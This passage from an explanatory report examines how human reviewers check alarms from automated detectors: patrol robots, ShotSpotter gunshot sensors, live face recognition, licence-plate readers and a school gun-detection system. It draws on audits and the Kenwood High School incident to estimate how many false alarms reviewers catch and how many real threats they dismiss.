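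The improvement came mainly from images in which the box was in the wrong place. For correctly marked cancers, judging first raised misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because participants stuck to their first answer. It made no clear difference to false alarms. This is therefore mixed evidence for hiding the robot's label until the operator has given her own view, which the section on experiments suggested.

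The correctly marked cancers are the closest match to what a patrol operator sees, because the robot has found most of the threats that reach her. If she missed 11% of those threats instead of 6%, system recall with the original robot would drop from 89% to 85%, without reducing the number of guards sent to false alarms.

Some of the improvement on the wrongly marked images may not be real either. Participants answered only "present" or "absent", so someone who reported a cancer because of a misplaced box got credit for finding it. They took about half a second to answer after seeing the box, compared with 1.3 seconds for their first answer, and Kunar doubts that they searched again.

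A patrol operator might respond differently from the students because she knows from the start that the robot has raised an alarm, whereas they began with an unmarked image and no hint. A site that wants to hide the label should first test whether this helps its own operators.

### Tired operators

Norton, writing for the trade site Professional Security, cites a study in *Applied Ergonomics* in which 42 professional camera operators detected only about half of the target behaviours during a 90-minute video review. That result alone doesn't show that the operators got worse over time. Norton also cites UK government security advisers' finding that concentration can begin to decline after 20 to 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. He works for Milestone Systems, which sells video software meant to relieve operators, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

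The operators in that study had to pick out behaviours from running video, which is harder than judging a clip that the robot has already selected. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar distinction between older vigilance experiments, where a signal soon disappears, and medical screening, where the image stays up until the reader moves on. An operator who can replay the robot's clip is closer to the medical reader, while one who has only live video is closer to the participant in a vigilance experiment and could miss an intruder through a moment's inattention.

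In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 trained US service members who stayed awake for about 24 hours. Each person searched sonar images of the seabed in four sessions, the last at 7 a.m. the next day. In three sessions, software circled possible threats, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. The other session, held while they were still fresh, had no cues.

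| With software cues | Rested | Half past midnight | 7 a.m. the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Trust in the software (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Confidence in their own false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The study found no drop in their detection, but this doesn't prove that the software protected them from fatigue. Nobody did the task tired and without cues, and the cues made no difference to detection when people were rested. Smith and colleagues think training and practice are the more likely explanation. Each person also had only five main targets to find per session, so the study could have missed a drop of a few percentage points.

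The fall in trust is also hard to interpret. The tired sessions came last, so participants may have trusted the software less because they had seen more of its mistakes. The rise in confidence is more worrying for a control room, because it suggests that a tired operator may sound surer of her mistakes when she briefs the guards.

Even without a decline, these participants made more errors than the operator in the theoretical example, rejecting about 20% of the software's correct cues and accepting about 25% of its wrong ones. An operator with those rates would confirm 7.6 of the original robot's 9.5 real alarms and 50 of its 200 false ones. System recall would be 76%, and 13% of dispatches would be for a real threat.

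### When the operator becomes stricter or more lenient

Rare threats make an operator more likely to dismiss real alarms. Frequent false alarms can have the same effect once she stops believing the robot. Deferring to the robot makes her more likely to confirm false alarms. The evidence doesn't clearly show whether fatigue makes her more likely to dismiss alarms or to confirm them.

These influences may partly cancel out. The mine-detection participants became more willing to report mines when a fairly precise machine raised more alarms, while the Y-12 guards gave up on alarms that were nearly always false. Alarms from most patrol robots are probably more like those at Y-12, so dismissing real threats seems the greater danger. But a new operator, or one who works with an unusually precise detector, could instead accept too many false alarms.

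The bell-curve model shows what such a change does. Suppose the operator's skill stays the same, but the amount of evidence she wants before confirming an alarm moves by half a standard deviation. With the original robot:

| Operator | Flagged threats confirmed | System recall | Dispatches to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 78% | 74% | 3 |
| As before | 90% | 85.5% | 10 |
| More lenient | 96% | 91% | 25 |

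The stricter operator now sends guards to three false alarms instead of ten, but she also dismisses more than twice as many real threats. A manager who counts only wasted trips would think she had improved. A steady fall in false dispatches, with no change to the robot, is therefore a reason to check whether the operator is still catching intruders.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

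Some evidence supports giving operators feedback. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students pick out faulty products with the help of an automatic aid. They set the difficulty so that students working alone would be less accurate than a good aid, which was right 90% of the time, but more accurate than a poor one, which was right 70% of the time. Half of the students learned after each decision whether they had been right.

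Feedback made students rely more on the good aid, and the student and aid together became better at telling faulty products from sound ones. Students given the poor aid still followed advice they would have done better to ignore, even with feedback. Feedback may therefore help operators who dismiss too many of a good detector's alarms, but it doesn't make up for a bad detector.

In ordinary patrol work, the operator hears about her wasted dispatches but seldom about the intruders she dismissed. If she learns only from the mistakes she hears about, she will require stronger evidence before confirming an alarm. The site has to give her feedback on missed threats too, for instance by staging some. Airports do this by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which also makes threats less rare for the screener, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray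 Baggage Screening?*.

Short bursts of practice may also counter the effect of rarity. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments on possible remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only remedy that raised detection of rare targets was occasional bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also produced more false alarms. A control room could try something similar by starting each shift with a few minutes of practice clips, many of them showing intruders, and giving operators the answers straight away.

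The evidence on second readers conflicts. Two people searching together didn't help in that series, but Kunar cites her earlier work, in which two readers missed fewer cancers than one. When the two readers worked in separate rooms, they were less inclined to answer "absent" than a single reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images with known targets was no better than having two people screen each case. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards also improved detection of rare targets, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

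Telling operators how often the machine is wrong is easy but has limited benefit. In the mine study, participants who were told this trusted the software more but were no better at telling mines from rocks. On patrol, where most alarms are false, knowing only the error rate could even encourage an operator to dismiss every alarm. Operators also need to know how much worse it is to miss an intruder than to make a wasted trip.

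The evidence for breaks is indirect. If concentration begins to fall after 20 to 30 minutes of watching video, changing tasks before then ought to help, but neither Norton nor Smith and colleagues report testing this. The service members had hours between most of their sessions, so their steady results are weak evidence about an operator who spends a whole night at the console. She may also need a different schedule from someone who watches video continuously, because her work comes in short bursts with long gaps. Until someone tests breaks on alarm work, a site could reasonably rotate its operators, as long as someone is always there to answer an alarm.

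## What do field records show when alarms are checked before police act?

Police often can't tell whether an alarm was real until an officer goes to look, and sometimes not even then. Nobody goes to look at a dismissed alarm, so field records contain much more information about alarms that people confirmed than about threats they dismissed.

Four kinds of alarm have left useful records:

| Alarm | Who checks it | What shows that it was real | Did anyone count missed threats? |
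|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm | Monitoring company, guard or witness | Signs of a break-in | No |
| Gunshot sensor | Company employee who listens to the recording | Casings, victims, video or witnesses | Yes, in New York, but only those police heard about |
| Live face recognition | Police officer or shop worker | An identity check | Only for the software, in staged tests |
| Licence-plate reader | Officer in the patrol car | The car turns out to be stolen | No |

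### Burglar alarms

When a burglar alarm trips, an employee at a monitoring company usually decides whether to call the police. In *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for US police departments, Sampson (2001) estimated that 94% to 98% of the alarm calls police receive are false.

The mildest check is "enhanced call verification", which the alarm industry favours. The employee calls the premises and then a second number before asking for police. An owner who set off the alarm by mistake can cancel it with a password. If nobody answers, the police still come. This check should miss very few burglaries, because a burglar would need the password to cancel the alarm, but it can't remove false alarms when the building is empty and the owner doesn't pick up.

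In December 2000, Salt Lake City police stopped responding to ordinary burglar alarms unless a private guard or a witness at the scene had reported signs of a break-in. Panic and robbery alarms were exempt. Police visits to burglar alarms fell by about 90%.

The alarm industry objects that this "verified response" gives burglars more time and makes owners pay for guards. Police departments reply that nearly all the old visits were wasted, and that officers who aren't answering false alarms can reach other emergencies sooner. Both arguments are reasonable, but the fall in visits doesn't show how many burglaries police still respond to. If a city had 1,000 alarms, 30 of them burglaries, and the rule cut police visits to 100, those visits might include all 30 burglaries or only 10.

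Citywide burglary figures also can't show whether verified response misses real break-ins, because they include buildings without alarms and change for many reasons unrelated to the policy. Dallas introduced verified response for businesses in 2006 and later dropped it, after opponents pointed to a rise in business burglaries. The rule may or may not have caused that rise. A better test would be to track each unverified alarm and record whether the owner later reported a break-in.

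A patrol robot could make verified response less risky. In Salt Lake City, a guard had to drive to the building, but a robot already inside can send video within seconds. Seattle police have required supporting evidence since October 2024, and they accept video, audio or witnesses. A robot's video could meet such a rule if the robot reaches the right room before the burglar leaves.

### Gunshot sensors and their reviewers

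ShotSpotter is the most widely used gunshot detection system in the United States. Its software detects and locates bangs picked up by microphones on buildings and poles. An employee of SoundThinking, which owns the system, then listens to the recording, looks at the sound wave, and alerts police if they decide it was gunfire. SoundThinking (2026) reported sending police 200,876 alerts in 2025, about 550 a day.

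The alerts in police records have therefore already passed a human check. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers 50,176 alerts that reviewers approved and police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, or 9.1%.

Nobody had recorded an outcome for 8,346 alerts. Without those, the share is 10.9%. The auditors also kept up to 8,379 alerts marked as duplicates. If two alerts reported the same shooting, officers might have filed the evidence under only one of them, which would make the system look worse than it was. But the auditors also counted every homicide as a gun crime because the data didn't name the weapon, which may have made the system look better than it was.

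New York's figures are similar. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, followed the 940 alerts that police received in June 2023:

| What police concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed, for lack of evidence | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

In the other months that the auditors sampled in 2022 and 2023, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%.

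Neither audit shows how much the reviewers helped. According to the New York audit, reviewers dismiss most of the sounds the sensors detect, but the audit doesn't give a count of those sounds. If 2,000 sounds had reached reviewers in June 2023, they would have spared police 1,060 visits, compared with 19,060 if 20,000 had. We would need that count to work out what share of false alarms the human check removes.

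### Why "no evidence" doesn't mean "no shot"

Officers can arrive at a real shooting and find no evidence of it. A revolver doesn't eject casings, a bullet may land streets away, and witnesses may not want to talk. New York police count a shooting as confirmed if they find a gun, casings or video, or if there is a victim, an arrest, an eyewitness or a 911 call. An unconfirmed alert has none of these, at least on the first visit.

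Based on the June 2023 figures, precision (the share of alerts that were real) could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if every one was gunfire. Critics tend to quote the 13% figure, but we can't tell from the record where in that range the true value lies.

New York police told the auditors that later investigation sometimes confirms a shooting, and that the true number may be higher. The department doesn't track those confirmations, so it can't show how many there are. SoundThinking argued that the audit used the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. That objection is fair if someone reads 13% as the system's accuracy. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about wasted visits, because officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert whether or not anyone had fired a gun.

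Denver's records raise the low end of the range slightly. Police there found casings after 6,672 of 25,217 alerts (26%) between 2020 and June 2026, according to CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026). Some casings may have been left over from earlier shootings, but officers don't visit every alert, so the share among the alerts they did visit was probably higher.

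Denver has in effect added a third stage. Police respond only if the system detects at least three shots, someone also calls 911, or the alert comes from a known hotspot, according to Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology*. The rule reduces police visits, but a single shot outside a hotspot gets no response unless someone calls 911. Neither outlet reports how many real shootings the rule screens out.

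Arrest counts are less useful than casings because they also depend on how fast officers arrive and whether witnesses talk, and the counts can be unreliable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (2026), researchers Divya Ramjee and Tian An Wong report that officers recovered a gun after 798 of 5,853 alerts in Detroit but made an arrest after only two. The gap is so large that the records may not link arrests to alerts at all. The city's police chief credited the system with 78 arrests in 2025 at one meeting and 256 at another. The researchers' study was still under peer review in June 2026.

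### What wasted visits cost

New York officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts that they couldn't confirm or found to be false. The comptroller assumed that one officer responded to each alert, so the total would double if officers responded in pairs. Police replied that officers already on duty answer the alerts without overtime, but those officers were still unavailable for other calls.

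Alerts can lead police to stop people, as well as take up officers' time. In Chicago, officers stopped 1,740 people after 1,056 of the alerts, and recovered a gun in fewer than two in ten of those stops. Some of the people stopped without a gun being found may have been involved in a shooting, so they can't all be counted as innocent. The figures also leave out any stop that officers didn't document or filed under another event number.

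The Chicago auditors then searched other stop reports for mentions of the system. In a sample of 72 reports, many officers had cited the number of alerts in the area rather than any particular alert. A false alarm can thus do harm after the officers have left, by making them more suspicious of the next person they meet there. A guard might similarly become more suspicious of people at a loading bay where the robot often raises alarms.

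The human check also adds a short delay, which averaged 43 seconds in New York. Officers arrived 3 minutes 50 seconds after the alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for outdoor shootings reported to 911. The comptroller puts the system's advantage at 1 minute 38 seconds, but that leaves out the review time. With it included, the advantage is 55 seconds plus the time a witness takes to call 911, which nobody has measured. Nobody called 911 for 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so the system brought police to some shootings they might otherwise have missed.

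### The gunfire that reviewers dismissed

New York's contract with ShotSpotter required the company to record two kinds of mistake. A "missed incident" is a confirmed outdoor shooting that the sensors didn't detect. A "false negative" is a shooting that the sensors detected but a reviewer or the software dismissed. A site with patrol robots would need a similar measurement.

The comptroller published the monthly figures for Manhattan in 2022. Over the year they add up to 1,518 alerts, 156 missed incidents and 57 false negatives. The contract calculates performance as:

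alerts ÷ (alerts + missed incidents + false negatives) = 1,518 ÷ 1,731 ≈ 88%

This looks like recall, but it would be recall only if every alert were a real shooting. In July and September 2022, police across the city confirmed only 20% and 17% of alerts. Applying those rates to Manhattan gives very different results:

| Share of alerts counted as real | Recall of the check | System recall |
|---|---|---|
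| 100%, as in the contract | 96% | 88% |
| 20% | 84% | 59% |
| 17% | 82% | 55% |

The lower rows make the fairer comparison because they count only alerts for which police found evidence. Missed shootings are likewise counted only if police learn of them, from a 911 call or a patrol. On that basis, the check dismissed about one in six of the known shootings that the sensors detected. The airport inspectors in the earlier study rejected a fairly similar share of the software's correct finds, about one in ten.

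These estimates are rough. Manhattan may have had a different confirmation rate from the rest of the city, and it was the worst borough for missed gunfire, partly because its tall, dense buildings and noise interfere with the sensors. The false negatives include dismissals by both people and software, so software may have caused some of the loss. The estimates also exclude shootings that neither the system nor a caller reported, and including them would lower system recall further.

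The contract's formula also counts every alert as a success, so a false alert raises the score. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts and 30 shootings that were missed or dismissed, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts about fireworks would have raised it to the 90% target without detecting any more shootings. The company owed the city a credit worth two weeks' fees for a borough if it missed the target there in two months of a quarter. The audit contains no evidence that reviewers sent false alerts to avoid this credit, but a contract shouldn't reward them for doing so. A robot company paid by the same formula would also benefit from confirming doubtful alarms.

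### When a reviewer changes the label

ShotSpotter's reviewers can change the software's label as well as dismiss an alert. If the software labels a sound a firework and the reviewer thinks it was a gunshot, she can send it to the police. The operator in the earlier serial model can't do this, because he sees only what the detector flags as a threat. A reviewer who can overrule a "harmless" label may catch some threats the detector missed, but she can also create false alarms that the software had avoided.

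The best-known dispute concerns Michael Williams, whom Chicago police arrested in 2020 over a fatal shooting in his car. He spent almost a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case. His lawyers said in court filings that the software first labelled the sound a firework, that a reviewer changed the label to gunfire, and that another employee later changed the recorded address to one near Williams's car.

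SoundThinking denies altering evidence for the prosecution. In a statement on the case, the company said that its system identifies gunfire, not people, and that police and prosecutors alone decide whom to arrest and charge (SoundThinking, 2026). It also says it contacted prosecutors to tell them the system isn't designed to detect shots inside a closed car, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. Chicago agreed to pay Williams $500,000 to settle his lawsuit.

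Fireworks and gunshots sound alike, and correcting the software is part of the reviewer's job, so a changed label doesn't prove that the reviewer was wrong. But a quick judgment that justifies sending a patrol may not be strong enough evidence to charge someone with murder. If the log keeps the original label, each change, and who made it and when, a court can at least see how the final label came about.

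### Live face recognition

In live face recognition, cameras scan a crowd and software compares each face with a watchlist. An officer looks at any match and decides whether to stop the person. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, observed six trials and followed 42 matches to the end:

| What happened | Matches |
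|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers judged it credible but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |

Of the 22 people whom officers stopped after judging a match credible, 14 were the wrong person. If all 16 matches the officers dismissed were also wrong, they removed 16 of 30 known false matches. That is just over half, much less than the 90% that airport inspectors removed and less than untrained volunteers managed with clear portraits.

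Nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whom officers let go, so some may have been on the watchlist. We can therefore use the trials to count the people officers stopped by mistake, but not the wanted people they let walk past.

The Metropolitan Police now reports far fewer errors. In the year to September 2025, it scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and counted ten false alerts out of about 2,000. These are the force's own figures, whereas independent observers counted the stops in 2019, but the difference is too large for that to explain. Most of it must come from better software and stricter settings, because the software produced only ten false matches for officers to dismiss. In this case, improving the detector did more to prevent wrongful stops than the human check had.

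Staged tests give some idea of what the software misses. In 2023 the UK's National Physical Laboratory added volunteers' photographs to a watchlist and sent the volunteers through crowds. At the setting the laboratory recommended, the software recognised about 89% of them, which is the recall of the detector alone. If officers dismissed one in ten correct matches, system recall would fall to about 80%. The police figures don't include such dismissals.

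Staff can approach the wrong person even when the face-recognition match is right. In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London told a shopper to leave after the store's face-recognition system had flagged someone else. Sainsbury's said that the software had worked and that staff had approached the wrong man. A count of false matches would miss this error because staff made it after the match. A guard who hears only "man in a dark jacket, aisle four" could make the same mistake, so he needs to see the picture too.

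### Licence plates in Los Angeles

Licence-plate readers compare passing plates with "hot lists" of stolen or wanted vehicles. In Los Angeles, there is no separate control room, so the officers who receive the alert in their car also check it and decide whether to stop the driver.

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that false alerts had led police to stop drivers whose cars weren't stolen. CBS News' *LAPD pauses use of Flock license plate reading cameras* reported 161 such stops in two months. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* also described the errors as traffic stops. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* reported an error rate of 32.3% and attributed the errors to Flock Safety's cameras.

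The audit behind these stories, the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), supports a weaker claim. Between August and September 2025, officers confirmed 161 alerts as correct plate matches, and "subsequent investigations determined the vehicles were not stolen." The review doesn't report how many of the 161 led to a stop. An officer might have checked the record from her car and driven on, so the number of wrongful stops in this group could be anywhere from none to 161.

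The 32.3% is the 161 wrong alerts divided by the sum of those alerts and 337 recovered cars. Including the 68 stops that led to arrests would lower the figure to about 28%. More importantly, officers took no action, or recorded none, on 4,575 alerts, and nobody knows how many of those cars were stolen. The 161 wrong alerts amount to only 2.7% of the 5,911 different plates that triggered alerts.

None of these percentages is a reliable error rate. The auditors found another 1,182 alerts for which officers had recorded the wrong action, often because several patrol cars had logged the same incident. The groups add up to more than the number of plates, so they must overlap or contain mistakes. The inspector general says the data aren't a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

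The 161 alerts came from Axon cameras inside police cars, not from Flock's cameras. In these cases the cameras had read the plates correctly. The audit points to lists that nobody had updated, for example after police had returned a stolen car to its owner.

### Did officers verify the alerts?

Under Los Angeles police policy, officers "shall attempt to verify" a license plate alert before they stop a car. They have to compare the plate with the alert, because the software can misread a letter or the state. They also have to look up the record on the patrol car's computer, because the alert doesn't show why the plate is on the list.

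The officers did the first check in all 161 cases, in that they marked the plate as a match. The audit doesn't show whether they did the second check before stopping anyone, so we can't tell whether they followed the policy.

Even an officer who followed it could be wrong. If she looks up the plate in the same outdated database that triggered the alert, the car will still be listed as stolen. Calling the owner or the unit that filed the report would be a more independent check, but it takes longer.

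Expiry dates could also help. Entries that Los Angeles officers add by hand disappear after three days, while those in the state database stay until the agency that added them removes them. Deleting stolen cars from the state list after three days would drop many that are still missing, so that list would need reminders to review old entries instead. A robot that checks faces or badges against a list can also make mistakes when the list is out of date. If nobody has removed a former suspect or added a new cleaner, an operator who checks the same list may confirm the robot's mistake.

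A wrong stop can be dangerous. In 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, officers used "high-risk" tactics, which generally means drawn guns, extra patrol cars and a helicopter. The auditors watched body-camera video of those 68 stops, but they don't report watching any for the 161 alerts about cars that weren't stolen. We therefore don't know from the audit how often officers pointed guns at innocent drivers.

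The police did stop using Flock on 11 July 2026, but the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD suspends use of Flock surveillance cameras over privacy issues* (2026) reports that the reason was a dispute over who owns and shares the data. Three days later, the Police Commission approved the inspector general's recommendations, including a standard way to document stops that begin with an alert, according to KESQ's *LA police commission OKs suspension of Flock cameras amid contract talks* (2026). If officers also record what they checked before each stop, auditors could use those records next time to answer the question this audit left open.

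### Alerts that nobody answers

The 4,575 Los Angeles alerts that officers didn't act on may include many stolen cars, because officers don't have to pursue every match and may be busy with another call or unable to turn around safely. An officer who dismisses an alarm has judged it false, while one who takes no action may not have, but in both cases a real thief gets away.

Oakland had a more extreme version of this problem. Its cameras produced more than 1.09 million hot-list alerts in 2025, or about 3,000 a day, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, a motoring site's account of a police report. Officers left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because they lacked the staff to respond, so the system's recall for those alerts was zero regardless of how well the cameras read the plates.

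### Which records measure harm, and which measure recall?

Records of stops provide the best evidence of harm. London's 2019 trials are the clearest, because observers followed each match from the screen to the identity check. Chicago's records count people stopped after gunshot alerts but don't show which of them had done nothing wrong. Los Angeles recorded whether police drew guns when making arrests, but not when acting on a mistake. Counts of police visits, such as those from Salt Lake City and New York, measure wasted work and provide only limited evidence of harm to the people police meet.

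Of these records, only New York's count of dismissed gunfire measures real threats that were dismissed after the detector had picked them up. The count combines the reviewers' mistakes with the software's, and it probably understates them because police can report only the shootings they know about.

The Salt Lake City records cover the periods before and after a stricter check began, but they don't count the burglaries the check missed. The other records describe systems that already had a human check, and they include no similar group of alarms that went straight to police. They can show that many false alarms got past the reviewers. To measure how many false alarms the reviewers caught, and how many real threats they dismissed by mistake, a city or patrol site would also have to keep the dismissed alarms and investigate a sample of them.

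## Why have armed police come despite human review?

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, responded by mistake to an alarm about a gun at Kenwood High School that three reviewers had already cancelled. Officers arrived seventeen minutes after the cancellation, pointed guns at a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen, and handcuffed him. They found the empty crisp packet he had put in his pocket, which confirmed that the reviewers had been right. Such confirmation is rare because hardly anyone investigates a dismissed alarm.

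### From the camera to the handcuffs

The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches images from their security cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of the times below. The dispatch time comes from the complaint in a later lawsuit, which International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* summarises.

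| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Just before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags Allen, and Omnilert's staff approve the image |
| 7:04 | School and police staff receive the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers, according to the complaint |
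| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Omnilert's staff let a false alarm through at the first human check. A company spokesman said the image "closely resembled a gun being held", so staff verified it and forwarded it within seconds. He said it still looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. Allen, who saw the image when police showed it to him, said "It looked like a bag of chips" (The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*).

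According to the complaint, the three officials who made the second check recognised the crisps and cancelled the alert within two minutes. They may have done better than Omnilert's staff because they took longer, or because Omnilert had sent them a short video as well as the still image. Neither explanation is certain, since nobody has published what the first reviewers looked at.

Under the school system's rules, nobody calls the police once an alarm is cancelled. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the police search, which would make Kenwood a case of slow review. The official timeline contradicts that order. Police came even though the review was fast and correct.

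### How the cancelled alarm came back

The principal had received the original alert too. According to a November 2025 report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, quoted in The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation.

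At 7:17, 11 minutes after the cancellation, she reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. She said she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken with police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

By the time the first officer arrived, the call had become a "suspicious person with a weapon". That description leaves out that software had raised the alarm and that people had since judged it false, so an officer who hears it has little reason to ask whether anyone has checked the picture. A control room that radios "intruder, east door" after a doubtful robot alarm also leaves out where the alarm came from and that it was in doubt.

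The school system first said that the principal had followed protocol. It later clarified that administrators are expected to deal directly with central security staff, and in its official update it described the alerts they receive as for awareness only. But the alert is a text message with a link to a video of an apparent gunman, which could lead an administrator to think that action is needed.

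WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the lawsuit alleges she "overrode" the cancellation, whereas the inspector general found that she never saw it. If the lawsuit is right, the school system needs a rule about who may reverse a reviewer's decision, but such a rule wouldn't have helped if she didn't know about the cancellation. A link that opened on a large "cancelled" notice would have helped in either case.

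The principal's report would also have been a poor safeguard against a real gun. If reviewers had seen one, they could have called police at 7:06, 15 minutes before police set out at 7:21. A principal who thinks the reviewers have missed a gun still needs a way to object, and the school system now tells administrators to call its head of safety. This preserves the benefit of a second opinion as long as someone answers the call.

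### What the inspector general recommended

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The inspector general recommended that the schools review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The report also recommended training twice a year for the senior school staff and police who deal with alerts.

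School officials told the investigators that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live. The investigators couldn't verify this because nobody gave them attendance logs. They found that the schools had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

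The app may help more than training, because a trained principal can still miss a text message while she is looking at a video, especially if she thinks a student has a gun. The app would help most if the cancellation replaced the alert on her screen, since she could also miss a second notice added below the first.

Cancelling an alarm in the app doesn't call back an officer already driving to the school, because the officer is listening to the police radio. The inspector general warned that schools lose control of alert notifications once police are involved, which could create dangerous situations, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

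Some complaints alleged that the software was biased against Black students, but the report found no evidence of this. According to the report, the software analyzes moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Even without race as a deliberate input, software can still make more mistakes with some groups than others, and checking for this would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups. Allen's grandfather, who still believes bias played a part, also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white, which a finding about the software can't show.

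### Does "under 1%" mean that 99% of alerts were wrong?

The schools have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required staff to notify police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* says the lawsuit cites the inspector general's report as finding that more than 99% were false positives. The figure doesn't establish that, because some alerts that didn't require notifying police may still have been correct.

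The 1% is the share of alerts that staff passed to police, so the true share of alerts about dangerous guns could be higher or lower. An alert about a real gun that a reviewer cancelled by mistake would count among the 99%. So would a correct alert about a police officer's own pistol, which is no reason to call for help. Some of the alerts that staff did pass to police may also have been false.

It also isn't clear which alerts the figure includes. Omnilert's staff check images before the schools receive them. If the figure includes only images that the staff approved, it reflects the combined performance of the software and the staff, and the software alone would have a worse record.

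Very low precision would still be unsurprising, because guns are rarely in view of a school camera. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the county's schools have 12 false positives a day. Spread over the 9,500 cameras in the inspector general's report, that is a low rate, about one per camera every two years, but it gives the reviewers more than 4,000 false alarms a year. Neither figure measures recall, because neither includes the guns the software missed.

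According to the complaint, the software gave the Kenwood alert a confidence rating of 90%. This can't mean that a typical alert has a 90% chance of showing a dangerous gun, because far more than 1% of alerts would then have needed police. Someone who reads the score that way could easily overrule a reviewer who has seen that the object is a bag of crisps.

### Fifteen copies of one alarm

Under the serial rule, a false alarm leads to a response only if every stage passes it on. This no longer holds when the alarm also goes to anyone else who can call the police. Someone who has seen the picture may still be worried and call, even after the reviewers have cancelled the alarm.

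Here is an illustration with an invented error rate. Suppose each of the 15 recipients has an independent 2% chance of acting on a cancelled alarm. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.98<sup>15</sup> ≈ 26%

Each person ignores a cancelled alarm 98% of the time, yet about 25% of cancelled alarms still bring a response. With five recipients, about 10% would.

The same 26% would badly weaken the operator's check in the earlier warehouse example, where she dismissed about 190 of 200 false alarms and sent guards to the other ten. If recipients acted on 26% of the alarms she dismissed, guards would respond to about 60 false alarms in total. They would also respond to a few real threats she had wrongly dismissed, raising system recall from 85.5% to about 88%. But the more lenient operator described earlier reached 91% with only 25 false dispatches. Making the operator less strict would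 therefore catch more threats, with fewer false dispatches, than copying the alarm to everyone.

This assumes that recipients are equally likely to revive a dismissed alarm whether it is real or false. A principal who knows her students may tell the two apart better than this, but she may do worse if she sees one alert a year on a phone while the reviewers see several a day.

The true rate in Baltimore County must be far below 2%. A 2% rate would have sent police to hundreds of cancelled alarms since 2023, and neither the inspector general nor the lawsuit describes anything close to that. But even a tiny rate matters when there are many alarms. If Engel's 12 false alarms a day each went to 15 people, there would be about 66,000 chances a year for someone to act by mistake. An error rate of one in 66,000 would then cause an average of one unnecessary police response a year.

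Real recipients' mistakes also aren't independent. A confusing text message may mislead several recipients at once, so errors would cluster and fewer separate alarms would lead to a response. A recipient who has read the cancellation can correct another, but nobody did so at Kenwood in the 15 minutes before police set out.

A robot company sets up the same bypass if it sends every alarm to the site's managers as well as to the control room. Managers may have good reasons to want the alarms, such as checking on their staff. The company could send them each alarm after the operator has judged it, with the operator's verdict at the top. If a manager needs the alarm immediately in order to lock doors, the company can note in the message that a review is under way and include the operator's number.

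### What the students allege

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, the principal, the head of school safety and police officers in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, which include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. The students want damages and an order to stop the schools using Omnilert until they improve their training and procedures.

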